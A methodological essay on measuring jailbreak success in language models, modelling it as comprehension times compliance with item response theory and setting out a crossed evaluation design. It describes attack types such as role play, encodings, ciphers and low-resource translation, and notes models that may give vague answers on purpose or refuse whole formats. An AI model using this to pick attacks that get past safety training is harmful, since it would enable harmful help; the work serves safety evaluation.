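# Modeling Jailbreak Success as a Joint Function of Model Capability and Attack Difficulty

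## What a jailbreak score measures and where capability enters

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to a user's text. During pretraining, it learns to predict the next word across a large and varied body of writing, and picks up languages, file formats, facts and skills that nobody set out to teach it. Developers then train it to follow instructions and, in safety training, to refuse some of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI, lists several methods, including reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. The first trains the model towards goals such as being helpful and harmless, and the second trains it to refuse harmful requests even in unfamiliar contexts and to resist users who attack it.

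A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give harmful help it was trained to refuse. According to the same review, the success rate of attacks on safeguards has been falling but is still relatively high. Evaluators usually report jailbreak success as one percentage per model. That percentage depends on both the attack and the model. The model affects it in more than one way, because a model has to understand a disguised request before it can knowingly refuse or usefully answer it.

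*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI's earlier models learned to either answer a prompt fully or refuse it. The weakness was that the decision depended on how the user phrased the request. The reasoning model o3, for example, fully answered a neutrally worded request for technical details but refused a request for the same details that was slightly more open about its purpose. For GPT-5, OpenAI based the training reward on the output, multiplying a safety score by a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1. A plainly unsafe answer gets zero reward however helpful it is, while a general answer that leaves out the dangerous detail can still score well. Evaluators therefore have to count harmful answers rather than missing refusals, which would penalise a model for safe answers that aren't refusals.

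### The parts of the measurement

The request, P, is the underlying harmful question before anyone has disguised it. An attack is a transformation of the request meant to avoid refusal, such as an encoding, a translation or a persuasive framing, and it turns P into a new prompt P′. The target model, meaning the model whose refusals the evaluator is testing, receives P′ and returns a response R. A judge, either a person or a piece of software (often another language model), then checks R against the original request and outputs 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for anything else. With one attempt at each of n requests,

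attack success rate = (1/n) × Σ J(Rᵢ; Pᵢ),

where J is the judge's verdict on request i.

These definitions follow Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They treat the target's settings as part of the test, including its standing instructions and the amount of randomness in its replies. They also count leaving the request unchanged as a transformation, which gives the evaluator a baseline. They treat the resulting rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, so it can be wrong in the ways any estimate can.

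An attack success rate depends on the number of attempts, which is easy to overlook. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. For p = 1%, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives a chance of about 60% in 90 attempts and about 98% in 400, with no change in the model. An attack success rate is therefore close to meaningless without a stated number of attempts, and the term here always means success within a stated number.

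Judges also make mistakes. When a judge marks a failed attack as a success, the error raises the measured attack success rate, so *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports each judge's false positive rate.

### Three causes of a safe-looking result

Suppose a developer has trained a reading-group assistant never to reveal how a certain detective novel ends. The request is "Who did it?", and the attack is to write it in a simple code. An evaluator sends the encoded question to three models.

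- Model A cannot read the code and replies with some friendly remarks about puzzles.
- Model B reads the code, sees what the question is after and declines to spoil the book.
- Model C reads the code, raises no objection and names a character from a different novel.

None of them revealed the ending, so a judge that checks only for the ending scores all three 0, even though only Model B did what its developer wanted. If Model A were replaced by a more capable model with the same safety training, the new model might well read the code and name the murderer. If Model C were replaced by a model that knows more books, the new model would almost certainly name the murderer. In both cases the attack success rate would go up even though nobody had weakened the safety training.

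Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, gave models harmful requests in English together with a translated web page and told them to answer in the page's language. They sorted 200 non-harmful Chinese and Hindi answers from four small models of 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is a rough gauge of its size). Only 40.0% were genuine refusals. Another 51.5% either claimed difficulty with the language or contained nothing usable. That share falls to 34.5% without vague, generic answers, which a model might give on purpose. An automated judge did the sorting, and no human checked its labels. Even so, a reader who counted every non-harmful answer as a refusal would have greatly overestimated how often these models refuse. In the six larger or closed models, refusal was the largest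 category in every language.

An explicit refusal is also weaker evidence than it looks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* that a model that has stopped reading the request may refuse everything in that format. Model C's kind of failure has been studied for longer. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced a judge that scores both the target's willingness and the usefulness of its output, and reported that attacks which get past safety training tend to make the target less capable. Judges that ignored usefulness had been overstating how well attacks worked.

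### Where the capability hypothesis comes from

The idea that capability might make a model easier to jailbreak goes back to *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed two reasons why safety training fails.

Wei and colleagues called one cause of jailbreaks competing objectives. Developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt whose instructions the model can't follow safely. One attack they tried sets rules for the form of the reply that an ordinary refusal would break. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 25% of requests under this attack, and to none when the researchers inverted the rules. They think a bigger model will have the same problem, because the conflict lies in what the training rewards.

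The other reason is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can learn to follow instructions in an unusual format without being trained to refuse in that format. Scale can make this worse, because more capable models can read more formats, and unless developers extend safety training to match, the range of prompts that a model understands but does not refuse grows. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which they called "safety-capability parity".

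Their experiment gives the idea some support. They ran 30 attack methods, counting the unmodified request as one, on 32 requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. They labelled the replies by hand as harmful, refused or unclear, where "unclear" took in replies from a model that had not understood the prompt. They also sent a harmless question through each attack as a control. Some of the results for two OpenAI models, in per cent of requests:

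| Attack | Target model | Harmful answer | Refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3 | 97 | 0 |
| None | GPT-4 | 3 | 94 | 3 |
| Role play | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97 | 3 | 0 |
| Role play | GPT-4 | 75 | 19 | 6 |
| Text encoding | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3 | 6 | 91 |
| Text encoding | GPT-4 | 34 | 66 | 0 |

GPT-4 resisted role play better than GPT-3.5 Turbo but was more vulnerable to the encoding, giving harmful answers to 11 of 32 requests, compared with 1 of 32 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave fewer harmful answers because it mostly could not read the encoded text, as the "unclear" column shows, and it also failed the harmless control question. Under a letter-substitution cipher, 62% of GPT-4's replies were unclear too, and Wei and colleagues guessed that a successor might read that cipher reliably.

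The study is a weak test of the hypothesis. It compares two models on 32 requests, and because the models differ in both safety training and capability, the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. The labels also didn't reflect whether an on-topic answer was accurate, so a reply like Model C's would have counted as a success for the attacker. The study did provide a clear prediction and a mechanism that other researchers could measure.

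### Two meanings of attack difficulty

Role play and encoding behave so differently that "attack difficulty" needs to be split into two quantities. Decoding demand (d) is how capable a target model must be to recover the request from the attack. Attack strength (s) is how much the attack lowers refusal in a model that has understood the request. Other things being equal, an attack fails more often as d rises and succeeds more often as s rises, so calling an attack "hard" is ambiguous unless we specify which quantity we mean. A persuasive framing in plain English has almost no decoding demand but may have high strength. An encoding has decoding demand, and it also has strength if safety training never covered it.

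The model has two corresponding properties. General capability (c) is how well it does on benchmarks unrelated to refusal. Robustness (θ) is its tendency to refuse harmful requests it understands.

### Two opposed expectations

There are good reasons to expect c and θ to rise together. A more capable model should be better at working out what a request is for and at applying its developer's rules to cases unlike its training examples. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models write human-like attacks on 29 target models, in more than 600 attacker-target pairings. The highest attack success rate against a target fell as the target's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, rose, and it fell steeply once the target outscored the strongest attacker. The exceptions were four early Llama models from Meta,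 which were far more robust than expected from their scores.

This finding has two limitations. The attacks relied mostly on ordinary language, so they needed little decoding and barely tested comprehension. The targets also had different safety training, so part of the decline may come from the developers of stronger models having taken more care. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that work from a first-person camera view, provides some direct evidence on whether understanding leads to refusal. Models refused 50.2% of the harmful requests they had understood and 24.4% of the rest. Understanding seems to help, but the models still answered about half of the requests whose harm they had recognised.

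A stronger model may instead give an attacker more channels. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, report that stronger Claude models lose less of their ability under attack than weaker ones and can decode disguises that weaker ones cannot. They measured accuracy on benchmark questions, which reflects comprehension and usefulness but not refusal. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) measures harmful answers and reports that one class of attack, which searches for effective text by numerical optimisation, became more successful with model size, rising from 33.44% at 1.5 billion parameters to 55.31% at 32 billion. The direction is disputed even within this class, since Panfilov and colleagues cite preliminary work by Nikolaus Howe and colleagues in which the same attack becomes less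 successful as Qwen2.5 models grow.

Inverse scaling means that performance gets worse as models get larger or more capable. If performance is measured by how well models refuse harmful requests, attack success goes up with size. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025), for instance, the smallest model of each family was the most robust to an attack on the model's written reasoning. A relationship is non-monotonic if it changes direction, for example by rising and then falling.

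That last pattern would appear if both expectations were right over different ranges of capability. Weak models would often fail to understand an attack, so extra capability would let more attacks through. Among strong models, which understand nearly everything, better recognition of harm would bring success back down. *JailBound* (2026) found a similar pattern, with attack success peaking at 14 billion parameters among Qwen2.5 models, 9 billion among Qwen3.5 and 12 billion among Gemma. It offers comprehension as one possible reason but did not test it, and warns against reading the peaks as a capacity threshold. Parameter count is also only a proxy for capability, and the models differ in architecture and safety training.

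### Log-odds and the logistic curve

To weigh these effects against each other, an evaluator needs a scale on which they add up. Percentages will not do, because they stop at 0 and 100: an attack that adds 30 points to a success rate of 40% cannot add 30 points to one of 90%. The usual remedy is to work with log-odds. If p is the probability of success, the odds are p/(1 − p) and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that,

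x = log(p/(1 − p)),

which can take any value, positive or negative. Going back from log-odds to probability gives

p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, log-odds of 2 to about 88%, and log-odds of 4 to about 98%. Raising the log-odds from 0 to 2 therefore adds 38 percentage points, while the same increase from 2 to 4 adds only 10. Plotted against x, the probability forms a flattened S called the logistic curve, which is steep in the middle and almost level at both ends. Panfilov and colleagues fit a straight line to the log-odds of attack success and then convert it back into percentages, which produces this curve.

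One consequence is that percentage-point differences can mislead. An improvement in robustness that cuts an attack's success rate from 50% to 12% is a shift of 2 on the log-odds scale, and the same shift would cut a stronger attack's success rate only from 98% to 88%. The other consequence is that a straight line in log-odds can't produce a peak, because the resulting curve only rises or only falls as capability grows. Multiplying a rising curve for comprehension by a falling one for compliance can produce a peak.

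## Writing down a model of comprehension and refusal

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that psychologists built for examinations. It uses a table of right and wrong answers to estimate each test-taker's ability and the difficulty of each question, or item. Ability is a latent trait, meaning that the analyst infers it from the answers instead of observing it directly. For jailbreaks, the test-takers are target models, each item is a request with an attack applied to it, and a safe response counts as a correct answer.

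### One trait is not enough

The simplest version gives each item a single parameter. Writing σ(x) for the logistic curve 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ),

P(safe response) = σ(θ − β),

where θ is the target's trait and β is the item's difficulty. A target whose trait equals the difficulty responds safely half the time. The two-parameter version adds a discrimination, α:

P(safe response) = σ(α(θ − β)).

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gives both formulas for safe refusals, then extends the second to several languages. For an item with β = 1 and α = 1, a target with θ = 3 responds safely 88% of the time and a target with θ = 0 does so 27% of the time. If α is 2 instead, the rates are 98% and 12%, so the item separates the two targets more sharply.

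In these formulas, θ covers every reason for a safe response, including failure to read the request, and the difficulty β is just as broad. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on testing AI systems with attacks, treats β as the strength of the attack. On that reading, most targets resist an attack with a low β, but only the most robust resist one with a high β.

That works for a persuasive framing in plain English but not for an encoding. To fit the results of Wei and colleagues, a single trait would have to make GPT-4 more robust than GPT-3.5 Turbo to role play but less robust to the text encoding.

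The two-parameter curve cannot switch between rising and falling. Its slope is α · P · (1 − P), where P is the probability of a safe response. If α is positive, the slope is positive at every θ, so the attack's probability of success, 1 − P, always falls as θ grows. If θ is a linear function of capability, the log-odds of success are also linear in capability, so success still cannot switch between rising and falling as capability grows.

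A negative α would only turn a falling curve into a rising one, but an average over many items could still have a hump, since rising and falling curves can add up to one. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, allow only positive discriminations. This is sensible if the trait is supposed to represent safety, but it means neither a single item nor the average can both rise and fall.

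A more flexible curve would not solve the problem either. *Item Response Thresholds Models* describes a class of models that allow any curve that does not decrease, but the obstacle is the assumption of a single trait that always moves the outcome in the same direction. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives a separate reason to doubt that assumption. It found that no single safety trait could summarise the eight benchmarks it analysed.

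### Multiplying comprehension by compliance

A target that gives a harmful answer has normally done two things: it has recovered the request, and it has then complied. The rules of probability give

P(harmful answer) = P(understood) × P(harmful answer, given understood),

as long as a target never gives a harmful answer to a request it has not understood. There will be exceptions, for instance when a few readable words are enough to guess the rest, but they should be rare for a request of any detail.

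Giving each factor its own logistic curve produces the two-step model:

P(harmful answer) = σ(a(c − d)) · σ(b(s − θ)).

The first factor, u, is the probability that the target understands the request. It depends on how far the target's general capability c exceeds the attack's decoding demand d. The second factor, v, is the probability that the target complies, given that it has understood the request. It depends on how far the attack strength s exceeds the target's robustness θ. The discriminations a and b set the steepness of the two curves. From here on, θ means robustness alone.

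Psychometricians have multiplied curves in this way since *Multicomponent latent trait models for ability tests* (Whitely, 1980). *Multicomponent Latent Trait Models for Complex Tasks*, by Embretson (formerly Whitely) and Yang (2006), explains the reasoning. Solving a test question often takes several stages, and each stage needs correct information from the one before it, so skill at a late stage can't make up for failure at an early one. Their model also includes a parameter for the chance of solving an item despite failing one of its stages, which an evaluator could use if such successes turned out to be common.

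The last ingredient connects robustness to capability:

θ = g · c + f.

Here g is how much robustness rises with each extra unit of capability, and f is a family offset, which lets one developer's models be more robust than another's at the same capability. The four early Llama models that were far more robust than expected from their benchmark scores would have a large positive f. A positive g is an association and doesn't mean that capability causes robustness.

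Whether attack success has a peak depends on the sign of g. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log P = log u + log v, and the slope of that sum with respect to c is

a(1 − u) − b · g · (1 − v).

The term a(1 − u) is the proportional gain from better comprehension. It starts near a for a target that understands nothing and shrinks towards 0 as comprehension becomes complete. The term b · g · (1 − v) is the proportional loss from greater robustness. If g is positive, this term starts near 0 and grows towards b · g. One term falls steadily and the other rises steadily, so they cross exactly once, and attack success peaks where

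a(1 − u) = b · g · (1 − v).

Below that capability, extra comprehension helps the attacker more than extra robustness hurts. Above it, the balance is reversed.

If g is 0, the loss term disappears and success rises towards a ceiling of σ(b(s − f)), the compliance rate of a target that understands everything. If g is negative, stronger targets are also more likely to comply once they understand an attack, and success rises towards 100%. So attack success never falls as capability increases when g ≤ 0.

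A positive g guarantees a peak somewhere on the capability scale, but the peak may lie outside the range of the models tested. If an attack is in plain English, every target may understand it, in which case u is close to 1 for all of them and only the falling side of the peak is visible. That would fit the decline that Panfilov and colleagues found with attacks in ordinary language. If an attack uses an encoding that even the best available model can barely decode, only the rising side would be visible.

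Evaluators can add a third factor for the usefulness of the answer. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) points out that a response can look cooperative and still be too vague to act on. It treats refusal as an intermediate signal, not as the final verdict, and gives each response separate scores for "Legitimization" and "Enablement". In the notation used here, the extension is

P(useful harmful answer) = u · v · w, with w = σ(k(c − m)),

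where m is how capable a target must be to answer the request well and k is the steepness of that curve. The peak condition gains a term on the left, a(1 − u) + k(1 − w) = b · g · (1 − v). There is still one peak, but it is lower and further to the right, because targets that can read a request and are willing to answer it may not know enough to help. A judge that counts any willing answer therefore measures a different curve from one that demands a useful answer, and can put the most vulnerable model in a different place. The two-step model leaves w out, which is reasonable when the requests are ones that all the targets could answer.

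### A worked example

In this example, a = 2, b = 1 and g = 1, and there is no family offset. The table shows an attack with d = 0 and s = 1 at six levels of capability, along with two other attacks for comparison.

| Capability c | Understands (u), d = 0 | Complies (v), s = 1 | Success, d = 0, s = 1 | Success, d = 2, s = 1 | Success, d = 2, s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
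| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

The success rate of the attack with d = 0 and s = 1 peaks at 0.46 near c = 0.7. There the target fails to understand 21% of the requests and refuses 42% of those it understands. These values satisfy the peak condition, since 2 × 0.21 = 1 × 0.42. The weakest target in the table would comply with 95% of the requests it understood, but it understands almost none.

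Raising the decoding demand to 2 while holding the attack's strength fixed gives a much lower peak of 0.14, near c = 2.2. The weaker targets, which were the ones likely to comply, can't read the harder encoding, and the targets capable enough to read it have robustness well above the attack's strength. Making a disguise harder to read can therefore make an attack less effective against every target.

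Raising the strength to 3 as well restores the original curve, shifted two units to the right, so the peak is again 0.46 but now near c = 2.7. In general, adding Δ to d and g · Δ to s shifts the curve to the right by Δ without changing its shape. For given values of a, b and g, the height of the peak depends only on s − g · d − f, the strength left over once a target is capable enough to read the attack. A new encoding that safety training has never covered may well have both a high d and a high s. If so, its curve would look like that of an old attack shifted to higher capability, and successive generations of models would pass through the vulnerable range.

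### Why the success rate alone cannot give the cause

In the example, the attack with d = 0 and s = 1 succeeds 12% of the time against two different targets, but only the stronger target is robust. The stronger target, with c = 3, understands nearly every request and refuses 88% of them. The weaker target, with c of about −0.9, understands only 14% of the requests and complies with 87% of those.

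The value of a product doesn't determine its two factors. If u · v = 0.12, comprehension (u) could be anything from 12% to 100%, with compliance (v) equal to 0.12/u. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because different values of the unknowns predict the same data. Running more requests would make the estimate of 0.12 more precise but would not separate comprehension from compliance.

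Knowing the target's capability doesn't solve the problem if the attack's parameters are unknown. Against the target with c = 3, an attack with d = 0 and s = 1 succeeds 12% of the time because the target refuses the rest. An attack with d = 4 and s = 9 succeeds equally often, but because the target understands only 12% of the requests and complies with practically all of those. If the developer releases a successor with c = 5 and the same values of g and f, the success rate falls to about 2% for the first attack and rises to about 86% for the second. An evaluator who had recorded only the two 12% rates could not have predicted these changes.

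Testing many targets helps somewhat. If success rises across a range of capability, growing robustness can't be the only cause, and fitting the two-step model may separate the curve into its factors. That separation depends on both factors being logistic and on θ being linear in c. Embretson and Yang tested how well such a separation works using simulated data from 2,000 test-takers answering 15 items. When the analysis included each person's results on the separate stages as well as the final answers, the estimated abilities correlated at about 0.93 with the true ones. With final answers only, the correlation was about 0.82.

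That is respectable, but the conditions were favorable. The researchers knew the correct model, the two abilities were unrelated, and the items differed in which stage was hard. Safety evaluators also have far fewer test-takers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had 192 language models in what they describe as the largest psychometric analysis of safety evaluations so far. Embretson and Yang describe other work that separated the stages using final answers alone, but it relied on earlier studies to predict how hard each stage would be. For jailbreaks, it is more direct to measure comprehension separately, for example by sending harmless requests through the same attack, and then divide the success rate by u to get v.

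A second identification problem is easier to handle because it concerns only the units. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, note that shifting or stretching the whole scale of a two-parameter model, and adjusting the item parameters to match, leaves every predicted probability unchanged. Analysts therefore have to fix a zero point and a unit. In the two-step model, benchmark scores fix both for c and d, but nothing fixes them for robustness. The predictions stay the same if we add the same constant to s and f, or if we double s, g and f while halving b. An evaluator can fix the scale by setting one family's offset to 0 and one reference attack's b to 1. Until then, only the product b · g has a definite value. The sign of g, which determines whether there is a peak, doesn't depend on these choices.

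### Adding the traits instead of multiplying them

The two-step model is a special case of multidimensional IRT, which gives each test-taker more than one trait. Multidimensional models differ mainly in how they combine the traits. *Misspecifying Non-Compensatory as Compensatory IRT* (Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi, 2025) compares the two main forms. A compensatory model adds the traits together inside one logistic curve, so a high value of one can make up for a low value of another. A noncompensatory model gives each trait its own curve and multiplies the results. The paper illustrates the noncompensatory form with an equation containing fractions, which a pupil can solve only by knowing both fractions and equations.

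A compensatory version of the jailbreak model would be

P(harmful answer) = σ(a(c − d) + b(s − θ)).

If θ = g · c + f, the expression in brackets becomes (a − b · g) · c plus a constant, which is linear in capability and so cannot produce a peak. The compensatory model also makes a strange prediction about targets with no safety training. If somebody strips the safeguards from the weakest target in the worked example (c = −2) until θ = −8, the model predicts harmful answers to the attack with d = 0 and s = 1 99% of the time, even though the target can read hardly any of the requests. The two-step model predicts 2%.

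Adding the traits makes sense where they can substitute for each other, or where each item depends mostly on one of them. The Stanford chapter uses an additive model of this kind, called compensatory, to find out how closely accuracy and robustness are related. Its test mixes ordinary questions, which depend mainly on accuracy, with attacks, which depend mainly on robustness. A compensatory model would also work as a simple summary of attacks that every target can understand, since comprehension then hardly varies.

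Some evidence from language models suggests that multiplying traits can work better than adding them. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several IRT models on 1,040 planning problems, using eleven language models from three families under different reasoning conditions. Prediction error on held-out answers was 0.357 with one trait, 0.353 with two traits added together and 0.325 with two traits multiplied. Using four multiplied traits lowered it only to 0.319. One of the two traits improved as models grew and reasoned for longer, while the other hardly changed. The results support the multiplicative form but not its application to jailbreaks, because the problems were planning tasks with answers that software could check and did not involve refusal.

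An evaluator may not be able to tell from overall fit which form is right. *Partially-compensatory multi-dimensional IRT models* (2016) simulated data from two models in which traits only partly substitute for each other, one of them a product model. The plain compensatory model sometimes fitted the data better than the model that had generated them. Tamano and colleagues report that earlier comparisons also found similar average errors, especially when the skills were highly correlated.

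That is not very reassuring here, because from the attacker's side the two "skills" are comprehension and willingness to comply, which are negatively correlated if g is positive. The average errors also hide large errors for some test-takers. Tamano and colleagues found that fitting a compensatory model to data from a multiplicative one underestimates the stronger skill of people who are strong in one skill and weak in the other. If the same bias applies to jailbreaks, a weak target that would comply with nearly anything it understood will seem less willing to comply than it is, and so safer.

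Evaluators don't have to choose in advance. *Multidimensional Noncompensatory, Compensatory and Partially Compensatory Item Response Model*, a page of software documentation, gives a formula with a parameter μ that runs from 0 for a compensatory model to 1 for a noncompensatory one. With x = a(c − d) and y = b(s − θ), and without the documentation's extra terms for guessing, it amounts to

1/P = 1 + exp(−x − y) + μ · (exp(−x) + exp(−y)).

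If g is positive, any μ above 0 makes the right-hand side grow without limit at both ends of the capability scale, so P still rises to one peak and then falls. The peak therefore does not depend on strict multiplication, but it does require that neither comprehension nor willingness can fully replace the other.

### Models that build in a peak

Unfolding models, also called ideal point models, can produce a peak from a single trait. In these models, the scored response is most likely at some point on the scale and becomes less likely in both directions. Most IRT models are instead dominance models, in which more of the trait always makes the response more likely. *Ends Against the Middle* (Duck-Mayr and Montgomery, 2020) applies an unfolding model to American politics. In a 2014 Supreme Court case about restitution for a victim of child pornography, the majority adopted a compromise. Justice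 Sotomayor dissented because she wanted the offender to be responsible for all of the harm, while Chief Justice Roberts and two colleagues dissented because they wanted him to pay nothing. A dominance model fitted only to the votes would treat these opposite dissents as a sign of similar views. In about a quarter of the cases in the study, the two ends of the court voted on the same side.

The model they use, the generalized graded unfolding model, starts from a larger set of hidden responses. Somebody can reject a proposal "from below" or "from above", and can accept it from either side too. The model then folds the scale so that both kinds of rejection count as the same observed response. For a response with two categories, and with x as the distance of the trait from the ideal point, the four hidden responses have these weights:

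- reject from below: 1
- accept from below: exp(α(x − τ))
- accept from above: exp(α(2x − τ))
- reject from above: exp(3αx)

The probability of acceptance is the sum of the two "accept" weights divided by the sum of all four. The parameter τ sets the height and width of the hump.

Jailbreaks are similar in that weak and strong targets both score 0, but for different reasons. An evaluator who has only success rates and capability scores can reasonably use an unfolding model to describe the hump and estimate where it peaks. The model can also fit a curve that only rises or only falls, as Duck-Mayr and Montgomery point out.

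The unfolding model is less suitable as an explanation. Its curve is symmetrical, while in the two-step model the rise depends on a and the fall on b · g. In the worked example, success is about 0.06 two units below the peak and 0.16 two units above it. More seriously, the unfolding model has one location parameter where the two-step model has two, d and s, so it cannot predict what would happen if an attack became harder to read but no more persuasive. Unfolding models are right for attitudes, because people respond to how far a proposal is from their own view, but nothing about a jailbreak corresponds to that distance.

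### Giving each kind of failure its own label

Tree-structured models address the problem by recording more than success or failure. *IRTrees* (De Boeck and Partchev, 2012) treats a response as a series of forks, each with its own trait and item parameter. In one example, people leave some exam questions blank. The first fork is whether a person answers, and the second, which exists only for those who do, is whether the answer is correct. Analysts can then estimate the tendency to skip questions separately from ability, along with the correlation between them.

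For a jailbreak, the first fork is whether the target understands the request and the second is whether it complies. There are three possible outcomes:

- not understood, with probability 1 − u
- understood and refused, with probability u(1 − v)
- understood and answered harmfully, with probability u · v

The last of these is the same two-step model, but with the tree we now observe from each response whether the target understood and, if it did, whether it complied. This removes the identification problem, provided the labels are right.

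De Boeck and Partchev mention two limits. First, the standard software they use cannot estimate discriminations, so a and b would both have to be fixed in advance. Second, no two branches may end in the same category. A success-or-failure score breaks this rule by combining "not understood" and "refused". Counting every refusal as evidence of understanding would break it less visibly, because a target may also refuse a format it cannot read. An evaluator who expects such refusals needs a separate check on comprehension and a fourth category for refusals without understanding.

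The hand labels from Wei and colleagues show how much the extra category can matter. For the text encoding, treating "unclear" as "not understood" gives u = 1.00 and v = 0.34 for GPT-4, and u = 0.09 and v = 0.33 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. On these labels, comprehension accounts for the entire elevenfold difference in attack success, because the two models complied about equally often with the requests they understood. But the compliance rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo is based on only three replies, far too few to show whether its safety training was as good as GPT-4's or worse.

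## Collecting results that can be compared

Pooling published success rates rarely works, because each study uses its own requests, attempt limits and judge. To fit the two-step model, an evaluator has to plan the comparison before collecting any replies.

### The crossed design

In a crossed design, every target model receives every request under every attack. One combination of the three is a cell. In order, the evaluator should:

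1. Choose one list of requests and send all of them through every attack to every target.
2. Send every target the same requests without an attack.
3. Fix each target's settings, including its system prompt (its standing instructions), its temperature (how much randomness goes into choosing each word) and the maximum length of a reply.
4. Repeat every cell several times.
5. Record for each reply whether the target refused, whether it understood the request and whether the answer was harmful.

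Testing 100 requests on ten targets, with six attacks plus the unattacked version and five repeats of each, produces 35,000 replies. All of them are worth keeping, since Chouldechova and colleagues warn that faulty comparisons are often impossible to repair later without detailed logs.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* used a similar design. It tested eight models on 264 requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm, with and without an attack. Across the eleven attacks analysed, the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% with one. Yet three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack. These models may have been robust, but they may also have failed to understand the disguised requests or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak, and the judge may have made mistakes.

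Refusal, comprehension and harmfulness need separate columns. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tested eight attacks on three small models with the same 50 requests. One attack translated the requests into languages that are rare in training data. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted 144 of the 150 cases as successes (96.0%), while a judge that graded the content counted 4 (2.7%). The researchers read 50 of the replies from one model, Vicuna, and 31 merely translated the request back into English. Such a reply is neither a refusal nor a harmful answer, but it shows that the model understood at least part of the request. Most replies reveal less about comprehension, so it still needs its own test with harmless requests.

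### Why attacks must share their requests

Targets refuse some requests more firmly than others, whatever the attack. A request's hardness, h, is how much more strongly a target refuses it than an average request. For a target that understands the request, the log-odds of compliance become b(s − h − θ).

Suppose an evaluator runs attack A on one list of requests and attack B on another, against the same target, with b = 1 and θ = 0. Attack A succeeds 73% of the time and attack B 27%, which correspond to log-odds of 1 and −1. Attack A may be stronger by 2 units, or the attacks may be equally strong and B's requests harder by 2 units. Both explanations fit the data equally well, because adding the same amount to an attack's s and to the h of every request on its list leaves every prediction unchanged. As with comprehension and compliance, more data of the same kind would not distinguish between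 them.

If both attacks run on the same request, the hardness cancels:

(s_A − h − θ) − (s_B − h − θ) = s_A − s_B.

*Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) tested its seven attacks on different selections of requests. Even without an attack, the success rate was 11% on one selection and 5% on another. The paper therefore compared each attack only with the unattacked rate on the same requests. This helps only if the unattacked rate is informative. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Llama 2 gave no harmful answers to any of the 50 plain requests, so its baseline doesn't show which of them were hardest.

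Comparisons between kinds of harm have the same weakness. Chouldechova and colleagues liken them to giving a student a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate-level test in another, then concluding that the student is better at the first.

Targets also need to be tested on the same requests. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) analyzed five models on four safety benchmarks, with four kinds of surrounding software. About 59% of the random variance came from particular models doing unusually well or badly on particular benchmarks, so two models tested on different benchmarks could easily be ranked in the wrong order. Five models were too few to determine how reliable an overall ranking would be. The ranking's estimated reliability coefficient was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88.

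### Settings and repeats

A harmless change to the system prompt can greatly change an attack's success rate. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with three attacks, keeping the text of each attack fixed and changing only the system prompt, which gave the model a personality trait such as conscientiousness. One attack's success rate against Llama-2-7B rose from 2% to 58%, and another's against Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54% to 2%. Harmful requests sent without an attack never succeeded under any of the system prompts, so testing with those alone would not have revealed these changes. An evaluator who wants to cover several system prompts should test each one with every combination of model, attack and request, instead of letting the prompts differ between models.

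Each prompt needs repeated runs because a target may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. According to *The Instability of Safety* (2025), testing each prompt once misclassifies 7.6% of prompts. Verdicts on the same prompt flipped at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Testing at temperature 0 gives steadier results but hides variation that users would see if the deployed model ran at a higher temperature.

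The paper recommends at least three replies per prompt. That may be enough to sort prompts into safe and unsafe, but it is too few to estimate a probability well. If the true chance of success in a cell is 50%, the standard error is 29 percentage points with three replies and 10 with 25. Averages over many requests are much more precise, so collecting many replies per prompt matters most when the evaluator wants to know about individual requests.

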